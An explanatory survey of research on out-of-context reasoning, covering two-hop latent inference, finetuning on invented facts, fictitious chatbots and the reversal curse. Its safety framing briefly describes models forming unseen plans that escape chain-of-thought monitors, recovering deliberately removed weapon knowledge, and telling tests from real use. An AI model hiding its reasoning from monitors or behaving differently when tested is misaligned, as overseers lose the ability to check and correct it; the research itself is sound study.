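# Out-of-context reasoning in language models: inferring facts never stated in the training data

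## What out-of-context reasoning is

Out-of-context reasoning occurs when a large language model infers a conclusion from premises that are in its training data but not in the question, without writing out any steps before it answers. For example, suppose a model has learned from one document that Ann was born in Lyon, and no document has mentioned which language she speaks. If a user asks what language Ann speaks, without mentioning Lyon, and the model immediately answers "French", it has probably reasoned out of context.

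Out-of-context reasoning matters for AI safety because one way to oversee an AI model is to read the reasoning it writes down, and this kind of reasoning is not written down. In the recorded talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2023) explained that models good at it could build up knowledge and form plans that nobody sees. They could also use the general science left in the training data to work out facts that developers had deliberately removed, such as how to build a weapon. Evans added that if models are bad at it, they have to spell out their reasoning to reach new knowledge, so a monitor could stop them in the middle of a plan.

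### The parts of a language model that matter here

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over a huge body of text and gradually adjust the weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Finetuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Whatever the model learns from these documents is stored in its weights, and it has no archive of them to consult later.

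The context window is the text the model can read while it answers, meaning the prompt and whatever it has written so far. Information can reach an answer through the weights or through the window. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) defines in-context reasoning as reasoning that relies on the information in the window, while the weights stay fixed.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to the prediction of the next token. The input goes through a fixed sequence of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta), and the new token is added to the context window before the next pass begins. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Humans can check the written steps, and later forward passes can build on them, so a long argument can extend over hundreds of passes. A model that must answer at once has to do most of the reasoning in the pass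 that produces the first token of the answer.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that a model can fail to combine two facts in a single forward pass if it stores them in the wrong order. To answer who is married to the performer of "Imagine", the model must first identify John Lennon and then his wife, Yoko Ono. If layer 20 stores the fact about the song and layer 10 stores the fact about the marriage, the pass has already gone through layer 10 by the time the model identifies Lennon. With a chain of thought, the order of storage doesn't matter, because the model writes "John Lennon" and then starts a new pass from the first layer.

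Some models may no longer pass information through their layers only once per token. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped transformers, which send intermediate results through layers again before producing a token. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), an informal test on the forum LessWrong, proposes that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts from early layers, which would ease the ordering problem described above. This is a guess, because the test compared two finished models and could not isolate the effect of looping.

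### Two definitions and where they part

*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a short primer by Evans (2026), gives the most recent general definition. Evans defines out-of-context reasoning as a model reaching a conclusion that requires "non-trivial reasoning" when that reasoning does not appear in the context window. His main example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, which depends on two unrelated facts.

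When the model writes out its steps, it first writes that Swift was born in 1989. The year is now in the context window, so the model only has to recall the 1989 laureate. It writes that this was Camilo José Cela and gives his name as the answer. A reader can see which year the model used and, if the answer is wrong, which of the two facts was wrong.

In the version without the steps, the user tells the model to answer immediately, and it writes only "Camilo José Cela". The year 1989 appears in neither the question nor the reply. Evans presumes that the model combined the two facts inside its forward pass, but the reply alone doesn't show how the model got there.

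Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) gave the older definition in *Taken out of context*. Their short version defines out-of-context reasoning as the ability to recall facts learned in training and use them at test time, even though those facts are not directly related to the prompt. They focused on recall because they wanted to forecast when models would become situationally aware, meaning that a model knows it is a model and can tell whether it is in testing or in real use. Such a model might recall a paper about a safety test during the test, even though the prompt never mentions the paper.

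They also give a more formal definition. Let *x* be a prompt, *M(x)* the output of model *M* on that prompt, and *d* a training document related to *x* in a non-obvious way, so that seeing the connection takes a "sophisticated semantic understanding" of both. The model does what they call sophisticated out-of-context reasoning if *d* influences *M(x)*, meaning that the output would have been different if the training data had included neither *d* nor any other document with the same information. For instance, *d* could be a paper that describes a labelled dataset without showing any of it, and *x* could be an unlabelled item from that dataset. A model that uses the paper's description to guess the label is reasoning out of context.

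Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is loose. They don't rigorously define "sophisticated semantic understanding" and appeal instead to the intuition that human experts have it and that older systems, which represent meanings as lists of numbers, don't fully capture it. They also acknowledge that "essentially all reasoning" by language models fits the definition to some degree, since all of it relies on information outside the prompt. Even a model that writes out its steps for a logic puzzle, for example, must already have learned what "if" means. Because reasoning can fit the definition to different degrees, an experimenter has to build a test in which the relevant document is known and its connection to the prompt is clearly indirect.

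Evans's definition moves the weight from the premises to the steps. He counts arithmetic without intermediate steps, such as working out 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))) in one go, although the prompt contains every number. For Berglund and colleagues, who bar chain of thought as well, the information that matters has to come from a training document. Crossing the two criteria gives four cases:

| | The model writes out the steps | The model answers at once |
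|---|---|---|
| The prompt contains the premises | Ordinary in-context reasoning | The arithmetic problem: Evans counts it, Berglund and colleagues have something else in mind |
| The premises lie only in the training data | The Swift question with steps: outside both definitions | The Swift question without steps: inside both definitions |

Most of the experiments in this field aim at the bottom right cell, where the context window contains neither the premises nor the steps.

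The phrase is slightly older than either definition. Krasheninnikov et al. coined it in a 2023 workshop paper, *Out-of-Context Meta-Learning in Large Language Models*, as a counterpart to "in-context" learning, and Berglund and colleagues credit them for the term. A fuller paper by Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, illustrates what they meant. One training document defines a meaningless string, say "xyz", as another name for Cleopatra. Separate documents ask and answer questions about xyz. When the model gets a new question about xyz, nothing in the prompt identifies xyz, so the model can only get the meaning from its training data, which is outside the context.

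Other papers use the term more broadly or more narrowly. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) defines it as recalling specific facts from training that are not in the context, which, read literally, would include naming the capital of France. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) defines a narrower subtype, in which the model has to infer new knowledge from knowledge it learned in training. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), makes a distinction that is useful here, though it was drawn for a different purpose. It separates retrieval from reasoning by how much the model has to transform information to reach the answer, and treats the difference as a continuum. The Swift question counts as out-of-context reasoning because it requires a little transformation,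 whereas naming a capital requires almost none.

### When the reasoning could happen

If the reasoning steps are not in the text, they must happen in one of two other places. Evans illustrated both in his 2023 talk, using letters to stand for facts. Suppose one training document contains the statement "A implies B", another contains "B implies C", and a third contains "A is true". The prompt contains only the question of whether C is true.

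The model might retrieve the premises one after another while it answers and combine them inside the forward pass. Or it might have combined them during training, so that its weights already hold something like "C is true" and it needs only a single lookup. Both explanations are possible with three premises. With a hundred, Evans thought it very unlikely that a model could retrieve them all in sequence without writing anything down, whereas gradual consolidation during training could in principle still combine them.

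He also suggested looking for such consolidation by training one model on "A implies B" and "B implies C", and a second model on those two statements plus "A implies C". If the first model has inferred "A implies C" by itself, the two models should behave similarly when asked about A and C, and have similar internal states.

### Four forms

The studies mostly concern four kinds of inference, and models turn out to be very unequally good at them.

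The example of Ann from Lyon illustrates combining facts. It uses two atomic facts, each a single stated relation between two things. Ann was born in Lyon, and people in Lyon speak French. A question that requires both facts is a two-hop question, and Lyon, which the question leaves out, is the bridge entity. A model can answer a separate question about each fact correctly and still fail the combined one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces the name for this failure, the "compositionality gap", to work from 2023.

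Reversing a fact was harder for models in the early experiments, though it looks easier. Evans's example was that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Any recent model can name Pfeiffer's son when that sentence is in the prompt. But when the fact was only in the training data, models that could name Cruise's mother failed to name Pfeiffer's son, a failure known as the reversal curse. A person would hardly call this inference reasoning, so how hard an inference is when the facts are written out is a poor guide to how hard it is out of context.

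The third form is inductive out-of-context reasoning, in which a model infers a pattern from many training examples, none of which states it. Evans gives the example of a model trained to pick the risky option in a series of financial decisions. The training data never contains the word "risk", but the model afterwards describes itself as "risk-loving". This description is a conclusion about the whole set of decisions, each of which gives only a small hint.

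A model can also act on a description of a behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained models on statements that a fictitious chatbot answers in German, with no examples of it doing so, and then tested whether the models would reply in German when playing that chatbot. Krasheninnikov and colleagues distinguish between repeating a statement and using it. In their example, a model has internalised the false claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome to the extent that it recommends travelling to Rome when someone asks how to get to the tower.

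### What a convincing demonstration needs

A correct answer counts as evidence of out-of-context reasoning only if the conclusion is absent from the training data, the premises are absent from the prompt, and the model writes out no reasoning steps.

A model could reply in German because the prompt asks for German, because the prompt matches a memorised training example word for word, or because the model has combined information from different training documents. Berglund and colleagues compare these three cases, which all produce the same output.

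The hardest requirement to check is that the conclusion was absent from training. Asked who is married to the performer of "Imagine", a model could answer "Yoko Ono" at once without going from the song to Lennon and from Lennon to his wife. Plenty of web pages mention the song, the singer and Ono in the same paragraph, and one of them may well call her the wife of the man who sang it. The model could have merely learned to associate "Imagine", "spouse" and "Ono", which would be a shortcut, a way to the right answer that skips the inference. Balesni and colleagues conclude from earlier work that memorised answers can explain much, but not all, of what models had achieved on such questions. The Swift question is a better test because it's hard to imagine why anybody would have written a sentence about her and Cela, at least before the example became known. Evans claims only that the answer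 is "probably not memorized".

Experimenters can easily keep the premises out of the prompt, since they write it. Preventing the model from writing out the steps used to be easy too, but it has become harder because many current models reason in a separate channel before they reply. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, could not switch this reasoning off for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. He used a workaround, counted every response that contained reasoning as wrong, and still allowed for a small chance that he had missed some. For GPT-6 Astra, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* relied on OpenAI's report of zero reasoning tokens in every sample.

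Filler text is a borderline case. Greenblatt found that Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-hop questions rose from 46% to 60% when the text after the question counted from 1 to 300. This arguably still counts as reasoning without steps, because the numbers contain no readable reasoning, but they do give the network more positions at which to compute.

### Kinds of evidence

No single method addresses every rival explanation. For example, Wang and colleagues note that an accuracy score cannot show whether a correct answer reflects memorised knowledge or actual reasoning.

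Testing finished models on real facts comes closest to how people use them, but it is the kind of test least able to rule out memorisation, because nobody can reliably search a whole pretraining corpus for every wording of an answer. Researchers can still make memorisation and guessing implausible. Greenblatt asked, for example, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. He designed his question types so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. He also avoided phrases like "the 17th US president", which is used so often for Andrew Johnson that a question containing it has barely more than one hop. On questions of this kind, GPT-4 got 9.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%, a gap that is hard to explain by lucky guesses.

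Researchers can also test for memorisation by estimating which training documents contributed most to a given output. If those documents state the answer, the model probably recalled it, and if they contain only the premises, inference becomes more plausible. These are estimates, however, and the method may underrate a document that states the answer.

Researchers can also look inside the network for the missing step. If something corresponding to "Lennon" appears in the middle layers before "Ono" appears near the output, the network is less likely to have gone directly from the song to Ono. But finding Lennon, the bridge entity, doesn't show that the network used it to reach the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites studies in which the network retrieved the right bridge entity but its higher layers often made no use of it. To show that the answer depends on this step, an experimenter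 has to change the step and see whether the answer changes too.

Mathematical analysis derives what a simplified network will learn in training. For that network, a proof rules out that a result was an accident of one dataset or training run, but it doesn't establish whether a full-size model learns the same way.

Training a small model from scratch lets the experimenter control every document the model sees, so it can't have picked up the conclusion elsewhere. But this setup is less realistic. Balesni and colleagues object that some of the successes with small networks depended on a training regime markedly different from that of the leading models.

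Finetuning an existing large model on invented facts is a compromise between control and realism. Balesni and colleagues made up people and finetuned a model on separate documents stating that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. If the model may write out its reasoning, it can state both facts before answering; otherwise it has to answer "Showing" immediately. Since these people don't exist, the model can't have learned the answer from a web page, and with enough different cities a lucky guess is unlikely, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the model combined the two facts.

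A failure is harder to interpret, because facts that a model learns in a short finetuning run may be less usable than facts that appeared in many forms during pretraining. In the same study, models that could not combine two invented facts could often combine an invented fact with a real one.

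## Finetuning on invented facts and testing what follows from them

Using invented facts, such as those Balesni and colleagues used about Russ and Hay, ensures that a model can't be remembering the answers from pretraining. The model could still answer correctly by guessing or by using some regularity in the finetuning data.

Experimenters measure guessing by asking the model the same questions before finetuning. They can also keep it from relying on patterns in the training text by choosing wrong answers that are as familiar to it as the right one. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) chose wrong answers this way in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using nonsense words for animals and their properties. If the right answer is "gruds are rony", a wrong option might be "gruds are zept", with "zept" taken from the training documents' description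 of another creature. A model that has only learned which words tend to describe creatures can't tell which answer is right.

### Descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots

Pangolin, the German-speaking chatbot mentioned earlier, was one of seven that Berglund and colleagues invented in 2023. Aardvark replies with a country's international calling code, Raccoon with the antonym of an adjective, and Albatross with a wrong answer. The others pick out a name, label the sentiment of a text, or repeat a fixed sentence. The finetuning data described these behaviors but contained no examples of them. Each test prompt gave a chatbot's name and a question, such as what the weather is like today. For Pangolin, any reply in German counted as correct. The researchers asked 100 questions per chatbot and averaged the results over all seven.

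At first they wrote one description of each chatbot and included 300 copies of it in the finetuning data. GPT-3-175B, the largest model they used, scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before finetuning. They attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task. Training on the data five times instead of once didn't help.

The researchers then had ChatGPT write 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that none of them demonstrated the task. Accuracy rose to 17%. The model still did clearly better than the baseline when only a tenth of the data was paraphrases and the rest was copies. They also added worked examples from three other chatbots, but these made no difference without paraphrases.

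They left open why paraphrases matter so much. Balesni and colleagues, who adopted the technique, think varied wording leads a model to learn the underlying fact, whereas repetition only makes it memorise a sentence. That seems plausible, since a model can predict 300 identical sentences perfectly without connecting "Pangolin" to anything else it knows about German.

A score of 17% is still low, and because it is an average, it could come from very few tasks. A model that always replied in German as Pangolin and failed every other task would get 14%. Even the smallest models learned to recall what a chatbot does when asked in a new prompt, but acting on the description was harder and improved with model size. Memory doesn't explain all of this improvement, because small models were also worse at the tasks when the description was in the prompt.

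In a harder version, the prompt referred to "Latent's AI assistant". The model had to combine one set of documents, in which the company Latent had released Pangolin, with another, in which Pangolin answers in German. The best score was 9%, by LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta. Berglund and colleagues still count this as out-of-context reasoning because, with one of their prompts, GPT-3 models replied in German to most questions. Nothing in an English question about an unknown company's assistant suggests German, so those replies are hard to explain any other way.

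Real training data also contains false claims about AI systems. To test whether a model learns which source is more reliable, the researchers wrote conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots and attributed them to two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained descriptions without a source, which agreed with TechNews in a fixed share of cases and with BusinessNews in the rest. The researchers then asked GPT-3-175B what the other 20 chatbots do.

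| Unattributed descriptions that agreed with TechNews | Test answers that agreed with TechNews (mean of five finetuning runs) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

No document said that TechNews was the better source, so the model must have inferred this from the pattern of agreement. However, this test only required the model to recall a description. When the researchers also required it to act on the description, their early results were inconclusive.

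In the last experiment, LLaMA-7B received up to one point for a positive film review and ten points for writing in German. After 500 training steps, a model finetuned on descriptions of Pangolin was replying in German 88% of the time. A model finetuned without those descriptions never discovered the larger reward.

### Combining two facts that the model learned separately

It's hard to tell from a score of 9% whether a model failed to learn the facts or failed to combine them. Balesni and colleagues tested for each failure separately in Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B (a similarly sized Alibaba model), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

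The experiment used 693 invented chains, each linking a person to their spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. For 450 chains, the finetuning data contained both facts and the answer to the combined question, once with the steps written out and once without. These chains were meant to teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243, the data contained only the two separate facts. Every item came in 30 wordings. The models were tested on the combined question for the 243 chains, for example in which city Russ's spouse was born.

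The models recalled the single facts perfectly. They also did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps, as in "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing." When they had to answer immediately, all four performed at chance.

Accuracy could hide a partial success, for instance if the model always ranked the right city second. The researchers therefore looked at the probability that the two open models, Llama and Qwen, gave to the right city. It was about the same as for a city picked at random from the other test answers. So finetuning on the two facts, plus practice on 450 chains, had not moved these models closer to the conclusion.

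The model may have failed because its layers stored the two facts in the wrong order. But if facts ended up in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should be around 50%. To test this directly, the researchers forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the marriages into layers 0 to 12 and the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24. Accuracy stayed close to chance. They also added a signal that trained the model to represent the spouse at layer 10 while it read the question. It learned to do this for the couples in its training questions, but not for new ones.

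### Easier conditions

The same model could do better when the facts were closer together. In one variant, a single training document stated that Russ is married to Hay and then that Hay was born in Showing. Llama 3 8B then answered some of the combined questions immediately. Irrelevant details between the two facts, such as Russ's height and love of bouldering, made little difference. Accuracy fell when facts about three other couples came in between. It dropped back to chance with ten couples in between, although the model still gave the right city a higher probability than a random one.

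It isn't clear that this is reasoning. Balesni and colleagues point out that a document that mentions Russ and later Showing trains the model to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ". The model may have learned that association from the finetuning data without ever using Hay.

In another variant, they skipped finetuning and put the facts about Russ and Hay in the prompt, mixed in random order with facts about ten other couples. The model again answered some questions without writing out steps. By the stricter definition, this is not out-of-context reasoning, since the premises are in the prompt. But it suggests that the model can make the inference in one forward pass when it doesn't have to retrieve the facts from its weights.

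The best evidence comes from tests that combine an invented fact with a real one. The researchers finetuned Llama 3 8B on statements like "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". The model could know from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. They then asked it who created Nadia's favorite language or when that language was released, without naming the language. No web page mentions Nadia and no finetuning document mentions Odersky, so the model has to connect the two facts through Scala.

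Across 17 such datasets, each with about 20 invented facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and answered about 65% of the questions on the real facts. It answered roughly 20% of the combined questions correctly without writing out any reasoning. The model is unlikely to answer a combined question correctly if it doesn't know the real fact, so the most it could be expected to get right was about 65%, and it reached a bit less than a third of that. Results varied a lot between types of question.

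Balesni and colleagues call this unequivocal evidence because they see no shortcut that could have produced it. That may be slightly too strong for one of their datasets, which gives Nadia Virtanen's country of birth as Finland. Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model might guess the country from it, but the surname wouldn't help the model guess her favourite programming language.

### Why two invented facts are harder

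Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model fails because it learns the bridge entity as an output in one fact and as an input in the other. It learns to produce "Hay" when trained on the fact that Russ is married to Hay, and to respond to "Hay" when trained on the fact that Hay was born in Showing. The internal state that makes "Hay" a likely next word may not help the model look up Hay's birthplace. Writing the name out solves the problem because the model then reads "Hay" as input on the next pass.

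The paper presents this explanation as speculation, and it doesn't account for the paper's most interesting result. The model could get from Nadia to Odersky even though Scala, too, was only an output during finetuning. Preliminary tests ruled out differences in learning rate, number of passes through the data and paraphrasing as the reason.

Perhaps pretraining has already connected Scala's roles as an answer and as a subject, since it appears in many texts as each, while Hay appears in only two facts. This explanation would fit the results, but the experiments don't test it. They also test only whether a model can go from an invented fact to a real one, not the reverse.

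### When the model cannot retrieve the fact at all

*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* had reported similar failures in 2024, with even simpler facts. The researchers invented people with names like XenoGlimmer and BlissfulHarbor and gave them birth years between 1991 and 2010. They finetuned LLaMA 2 13B until it correctly answered more than 90% of the questions about the training facts, then asked it questions whose answers followed from two of those facts. For example, if the training facts were that BlissfulHarbor was born in 2010 and that XenoGlimmer was born in the same year, they asked when XenoGlimmer was born.

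The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three such inferences. "Side by side" means the two facts appeared next to each other in the same training text.

| What the model has to infer | Guessing | Facts in separate texts | Facts side by side | Facts in the prompt | After training to write out the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From two birth years, whether they are the same | 50 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 100 | 93.5 |
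| From one birth year and "born in the same year", the other birth year | 5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 100 | 7.5 |
| From two statements of "born in the same year", whether a third pair matches | 50 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 89.3 | 52.0 |

The last column shows two different problems. Writing down the two birth years before comparing them nearly solves that task, so the model had the facts but couldn't use them silently. Writing hardly helps with the other two inferences. The model produced sentences of the right form but named the right connecting person in 0% of cases, so it failed to recall the facts it needed to reason from.

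The training format may explain the failure. The model had learned who shares a birth year from yes-or-no questions that contained both names, so it never had to produce one name when given the other. The paper links the failure to the reversal curse.

This may also be why placing facts side by side did so little here, although it helped in the experiments with married couples. Balesni and colleagues always put their two facts in the order needed to answer the question, to avoid reversal. The choice of model is a less likely reason, because the 2024 study got consistent results with Llama 3 8B too.

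In the same study, ten thousand worked examples of the inferences raised the scores only to 56%, 7.5% and 59.5%, in the order of the table. When the model learned a birth year in English along with the translation of the person's name, it gave the correct year in the other language in 18% of cases for German and 4% for Arabic. Guessing would be right about 5% of the time. Some of the German success may come from names that look alike, since the German version of XenoGlimmer is XenoSchimmer.

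### Training only the new words

When finetuning changes all of a model's weights, it is hard to tell whether the model could already reason in a certain way or has just learned to. In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by adding new tokens to the model's vocabulary and training only their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens when the network reads them. The original weights stayed the same, so anything the model learned about the new tokens had to be stored in their embeddings.

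They taught Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B facts about "less than", equality and "is a proper subset of". For "less than", they trained the models on questions establishing that the first new token is less than the second, the second less than the third, and so on through a chain of ten. They tested the models on pairs further apart, such as the second and the seventh, and on whether the relation holds in reverse, which it doesn't.

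With only these minimal facts, Llama scored 97% or more on the distant pairs, but it had evidently learned to accept every statement. Every "less than" statement in training was true, so a model that accepted all of them would score 100% on these pairs. On reversed pairs, where it should have rejected the statement, Llama got 1% right. Shaki and colleagues rate this setting as inconclusive overall.

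Adding examples of false statements changed the results. Averaged over all relations, Llama scored 65% and Mistral 60%, compared with 49% for a model that answers yes and no in the same proportion as in training. For "less than", Llama scored 61% on tokens two places apart and 90% on tokens nine places apart.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model followed the chain link by link, because a longer chain would give it more chances to make a mistake. Shaki and colleagues compare the result to an effect in people, who compare numbers faster and more accurately when the numbers are far apart. When they averaged the embeddings from ten training runs and plotted them in two dimensions, the tokens lay in order along a curve, much like the model's embeddings for the numbers 0 to 99. The pattern was not visible in single runs.

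If the embeddings encode positions on a scale, training has already combined the separate facts, and the model only has to compare two positions when it answers. This would be an example of the gradual consolidation Evans proposed as an alternative to retrieving premises one by one. But it doesn't work for every relation. For chains of equalities, Llama's accuracy fell from 57% at two steps to 45% at four.

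### The same facts in the prompt

Lampinen and colleagues made a more systematic comparison by either finetuning Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, on a set of documents or putting the same documents in its prompt. For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the sets were repetitive and long prompts made the model less accurate. In both cases, they scored the answer options by the probability the model assigned to each, so it couldn't write out any steps. The main difference was whether the premises were in the finetuning data or the prompt.

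One test used syllogisms, such as inferring that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The model did better than chance after finetuning on the statements, and much better when they were in the prompt. The researchers warn that even the modest success of finetuning may not come from logical reasoning. A model that has learned "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" might favour "All X include Z" just because it associates X with Y and Y with Z. If "all" becomes "some", the same association leads to an invalid conclusion.

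Their largest test used a system of 110 categories, modelled on real animals and objects but with every noun, verb and adjective replaced by a nonsense word. A typical question required the model to conclude that gruds are rony from the facts that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, just as dogs are warm-blooded because dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. The model again did moderately better when the facts were in the prompt than when it was finetuned on them. When the only fact it had about a category was which larger category it belonged to, it did badly with both methods.

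Shaki and colleagues found cases where training on the facts worked better than putting them in the prompt. With the "less than" facts in the prompt, Llama 3 8B scored only 37% to 39% on distant pairs, well below its score with trained embeddings. The two studies differ in model, scoring and type of fact, so it's hard to say why their results differ. Putting the facts in the prompt usually works better than finetuning on them, but apparently not for every model and every relation.

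Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to close most of the gap. They put the whole dataset in a model's prompt, had it write out what follows from each document, and added these inferences to the finetuning data. The finetuned model then often did better than one with the facts in its prompt. This is useful for training, but the test no longer measures out-of-context reasoning, because many of the conclusions are now in the training data.

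### Reasoning in writing over remembered facts

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (April 2026), Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen taught a model to think in writing before it answers, without changing the training documents. They finetuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7,140 documents about one invented set of categories and 7,140 about a second, unrelated set. A separate model then wrote a few examples of how to recall relevant facts and check them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 974 questions about the first set, rewarding correct answers.

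On syllogisms about the first set, the model did about as well as one that had all the documents in its prompt. It did similarly well on the second set, although it had never practised answering questions about that set. Adding written-out inferences about the first set to the training documents, as in the earlier study, brought no measurable gain on the second. The models used for comparison also went through reinforcement learning but had to answer without writing out steps, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain the difference. Reversed facts remained difficult, except where the model could reach the answer indirectly through other facts.

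These gains are not out-of-context reasoning in the strict sense, because the model writes that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony before it concludes that gruds are rony, as it would if it answered the Swift question step by step.

The study also shows that finetuning stored the facts in a usable form. If the facts had been missing or garbled, the model could not have reached the right conclusions about the second set, however much it wrote.

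### From small finetuning sets to pretraining

All of these experiments teach a model a small number of facts in a short time, so it's uncertain how much they reveal about facts learned in pretraining. Berglund and colleagues thought inferences from pretraining facts could be harder, because the model might struggle to retrieve the right document from a much larger and more varied body of text, or easier, because it might build what it reads into a richer picture of the world. They also note that their tasks were familiar to GPT-3 from pretraining, so the models only had to connect a name to a known skill, not learn a skill from its description.

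Balesni and colleagues defend finetuning as a reasonable stand-in for pretraining because their models could use the new facts when they wrote out their reasoning, and because other researchers have found the reversal curse in both pretrained and finetuned models. This is a fair defence of finetuning as a way to store facts. But their models succeeded when one of the two facts was real, which makes it hard to generalise from their failure when both were invented. Likewise, Berglund and colleagues would have found no ability if they had stopped after the 300 identical copies.

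The newest model in these experiments is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, and the chance-level results with invented couples come from GPT-4o and smaller models. Later models may be better at combining two invented facts, since Greenblatt found large gains on real facts between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro. His tests don't show whether this is true, because the models learned those real facts in pretraining.

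## The reversal curse: why "A is B" does not give "B is A"

A model trained on "A is B" cannot answer "A" when a question mentions only B. This reversal curse could explain some of the failures with two invented facts, but it also appears with a single fact. Two researchers noticed it while working on Pangolin and the other fictitious chatbots, and Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) then studied it separately in *The Reversal Curse*.

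### Invented celebrities

For the first experiment, the researchers used GPT-4 to generate made-up names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and paired them at random. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that random pairing keeps the facts from matching or contradicting anything in the pretraining data. Each description fits only one person, so a question that gives the description has one right answer.

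The finetuning data gave the name first for 30 of these people and the description first for another 30. Each fact came in 30 wordings, all in the same order. For a third group of 30, the data contained both orders in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. The researchers then asked the model about the first two groups, using new wordings. The table shows how often GPT-3-175B gave exactly the right answer.

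| Order in the finetuning data | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to the scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The zeros are more striking because picking one of the 30 candidate names at random would be right 3.3% of the time.

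A model could score zero even if finetuning had made the right name slightly more likely. The researchers therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the finetuning data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 finetuning runs, three for each of four model sizes. In 11 of the 12, the right name was on average slightly less likely than the random one.

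They varied the training settings, repeated the test with Llama 7B, and enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, but none of this helped. Paraphrases had made the chatbot experiments succeed, but here the model did not learn a fact in the reverse order even after training on 100 paraphrases in the original order.

Llama models showed the same pattern when trained on instructions. Some learned from instructions like "Answer *question* with *answer*", and others from the equivalent "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*". When later asked the questions without the instructions, the first group answered correctly more than 80% of the time. The second group did so less than 7% of the time, which the researchers attributed to chance.

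Two other groups found the effect independently at about the same time. Allen-Zhu and Li saw it in models they trained from scratch on synthetic biographies. Grosse and colleagues found it using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributes to an output.

### Celebrities and their parents

The second experiment used real people and no finetuning. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. It could name 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child. A parent may have several children, so they asked ten times and counted the pair as a success if the celebrity came up at least once. GPT-4 succeeded for 33% of the pairs. (The paper gives 28% in another place.)

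The figures of 79% and 33% understate the gap, because the second question covered only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. On those pairs, GPT-4 answered the first question correctly 100% of the time and the second 33% of the time.

One of the pairs on which GPT-4 failed is Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. The model names Pfeiffer when asked who Cruise's mother is, so it can't be missing the fact, but it fails to name Cruise when asked who Pfeiffer's son is.

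One possible reason is that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which made it avoid some questions about celebrities' parents. But Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

GPT-4's results on real celebrities are hard to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in its training data. GPT-4 may have succeeded on a third of the pairs because its training data included those facts with the parent first, for instance when the parent was famous too. It may also have inferred some of them. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the failures come from facts that rarely appear with the parent first, but they can't check this and call their conclusions tentative. Training data also contains far more about Tom Cruise than about Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and a rare name might be a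 poor cue in either direction. The experiment with invented celebrities avoids both problems, so it is stronger evidence.

Song lyrics are a useful check because people almost always write them out from beginning to end, which leaves little doubt about the order in which a model read the lines. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (March 2024) asked GPT-4 about two neighbouring lines of the US national anthem. GPT-4 correctly produced the second line when given the first. In this one example, when given the second line and asked what comes before it, GPT-4 wrongly answered with the line about the rockets' red glare, which comes earlier in the song.

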